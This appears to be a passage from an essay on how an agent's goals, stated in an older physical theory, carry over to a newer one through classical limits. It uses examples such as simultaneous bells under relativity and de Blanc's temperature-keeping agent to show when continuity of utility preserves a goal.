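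This approach also requires a choice. *The classical limit of a state on the Weyl algebra* (2017) states that a quantum state has a classical limit only relative to a chosen way of linking quantities at different values of ħ, and that the limit can be defined in many other ways. Even when a limit is singular in some respect, the new theory may still explain the old theory's terms. In *Emergence and singular limits*, Wayne (2012) uses a nonlinear oscillator to show that a lower-level theory can fully explain higher-level properties even when the limit between the two levels is singular.

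### Goals stated in the older theory

If a limit is singular in the quantities an agent cares about, values under the new theory need not approach the old ones, however small the parameter is. Continuity then doesn't determine what the agent's goal should become, so someone has to decide. If those quantities do converge and utility depends on them continuously, the agent can keep its goal with an error that goes to zero with the parameter.

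Suppose an agent wants two bells 1,000 km apart to ring at the same time. In Newton's theory, they either do or don't, but in relativity the answer depends on the observer. Someone flying past at 300 metres per second may disagree with someone on the ground by about 3 nanoseconds. If the agent's utility falls gradually as the gap between the rings grows to a second, the disagreement hardly changes its utility. If the agent gets utility 1 for exact simultaneity and 0 otherwise, the same 3 nanoseconds can reduce its utility from 1 to 0. This utility function was already discontinuous in the time gap under Newton's theory, so no choice of topology on spacetimes will remove the discontinuity.

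De Blanc's agent, which wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, is in a better position because temperature summarises the behaviour of a huge number of particles, and the agent doesn't need to know where any one of them is. *The classical limit as an approximation* (Feintzeig, 2018) makes precise how a theory can hold approximately on certain scales, and a goal about a room's temperature concerns only scales on which classical physics works well. This approximation wouldn't help an agent that wanted a single particle to have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, because no quantum state satisfies that goal.

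A limit guarantees a small error only when the parameter is small enough, and an agent can't choose the value of ħ or the speed of light. Newtonian goals about trains carry over to relativity almost perfectly, but Newtonian goals about particles in an accelerator may not, even though the limit between the two theories is the same.
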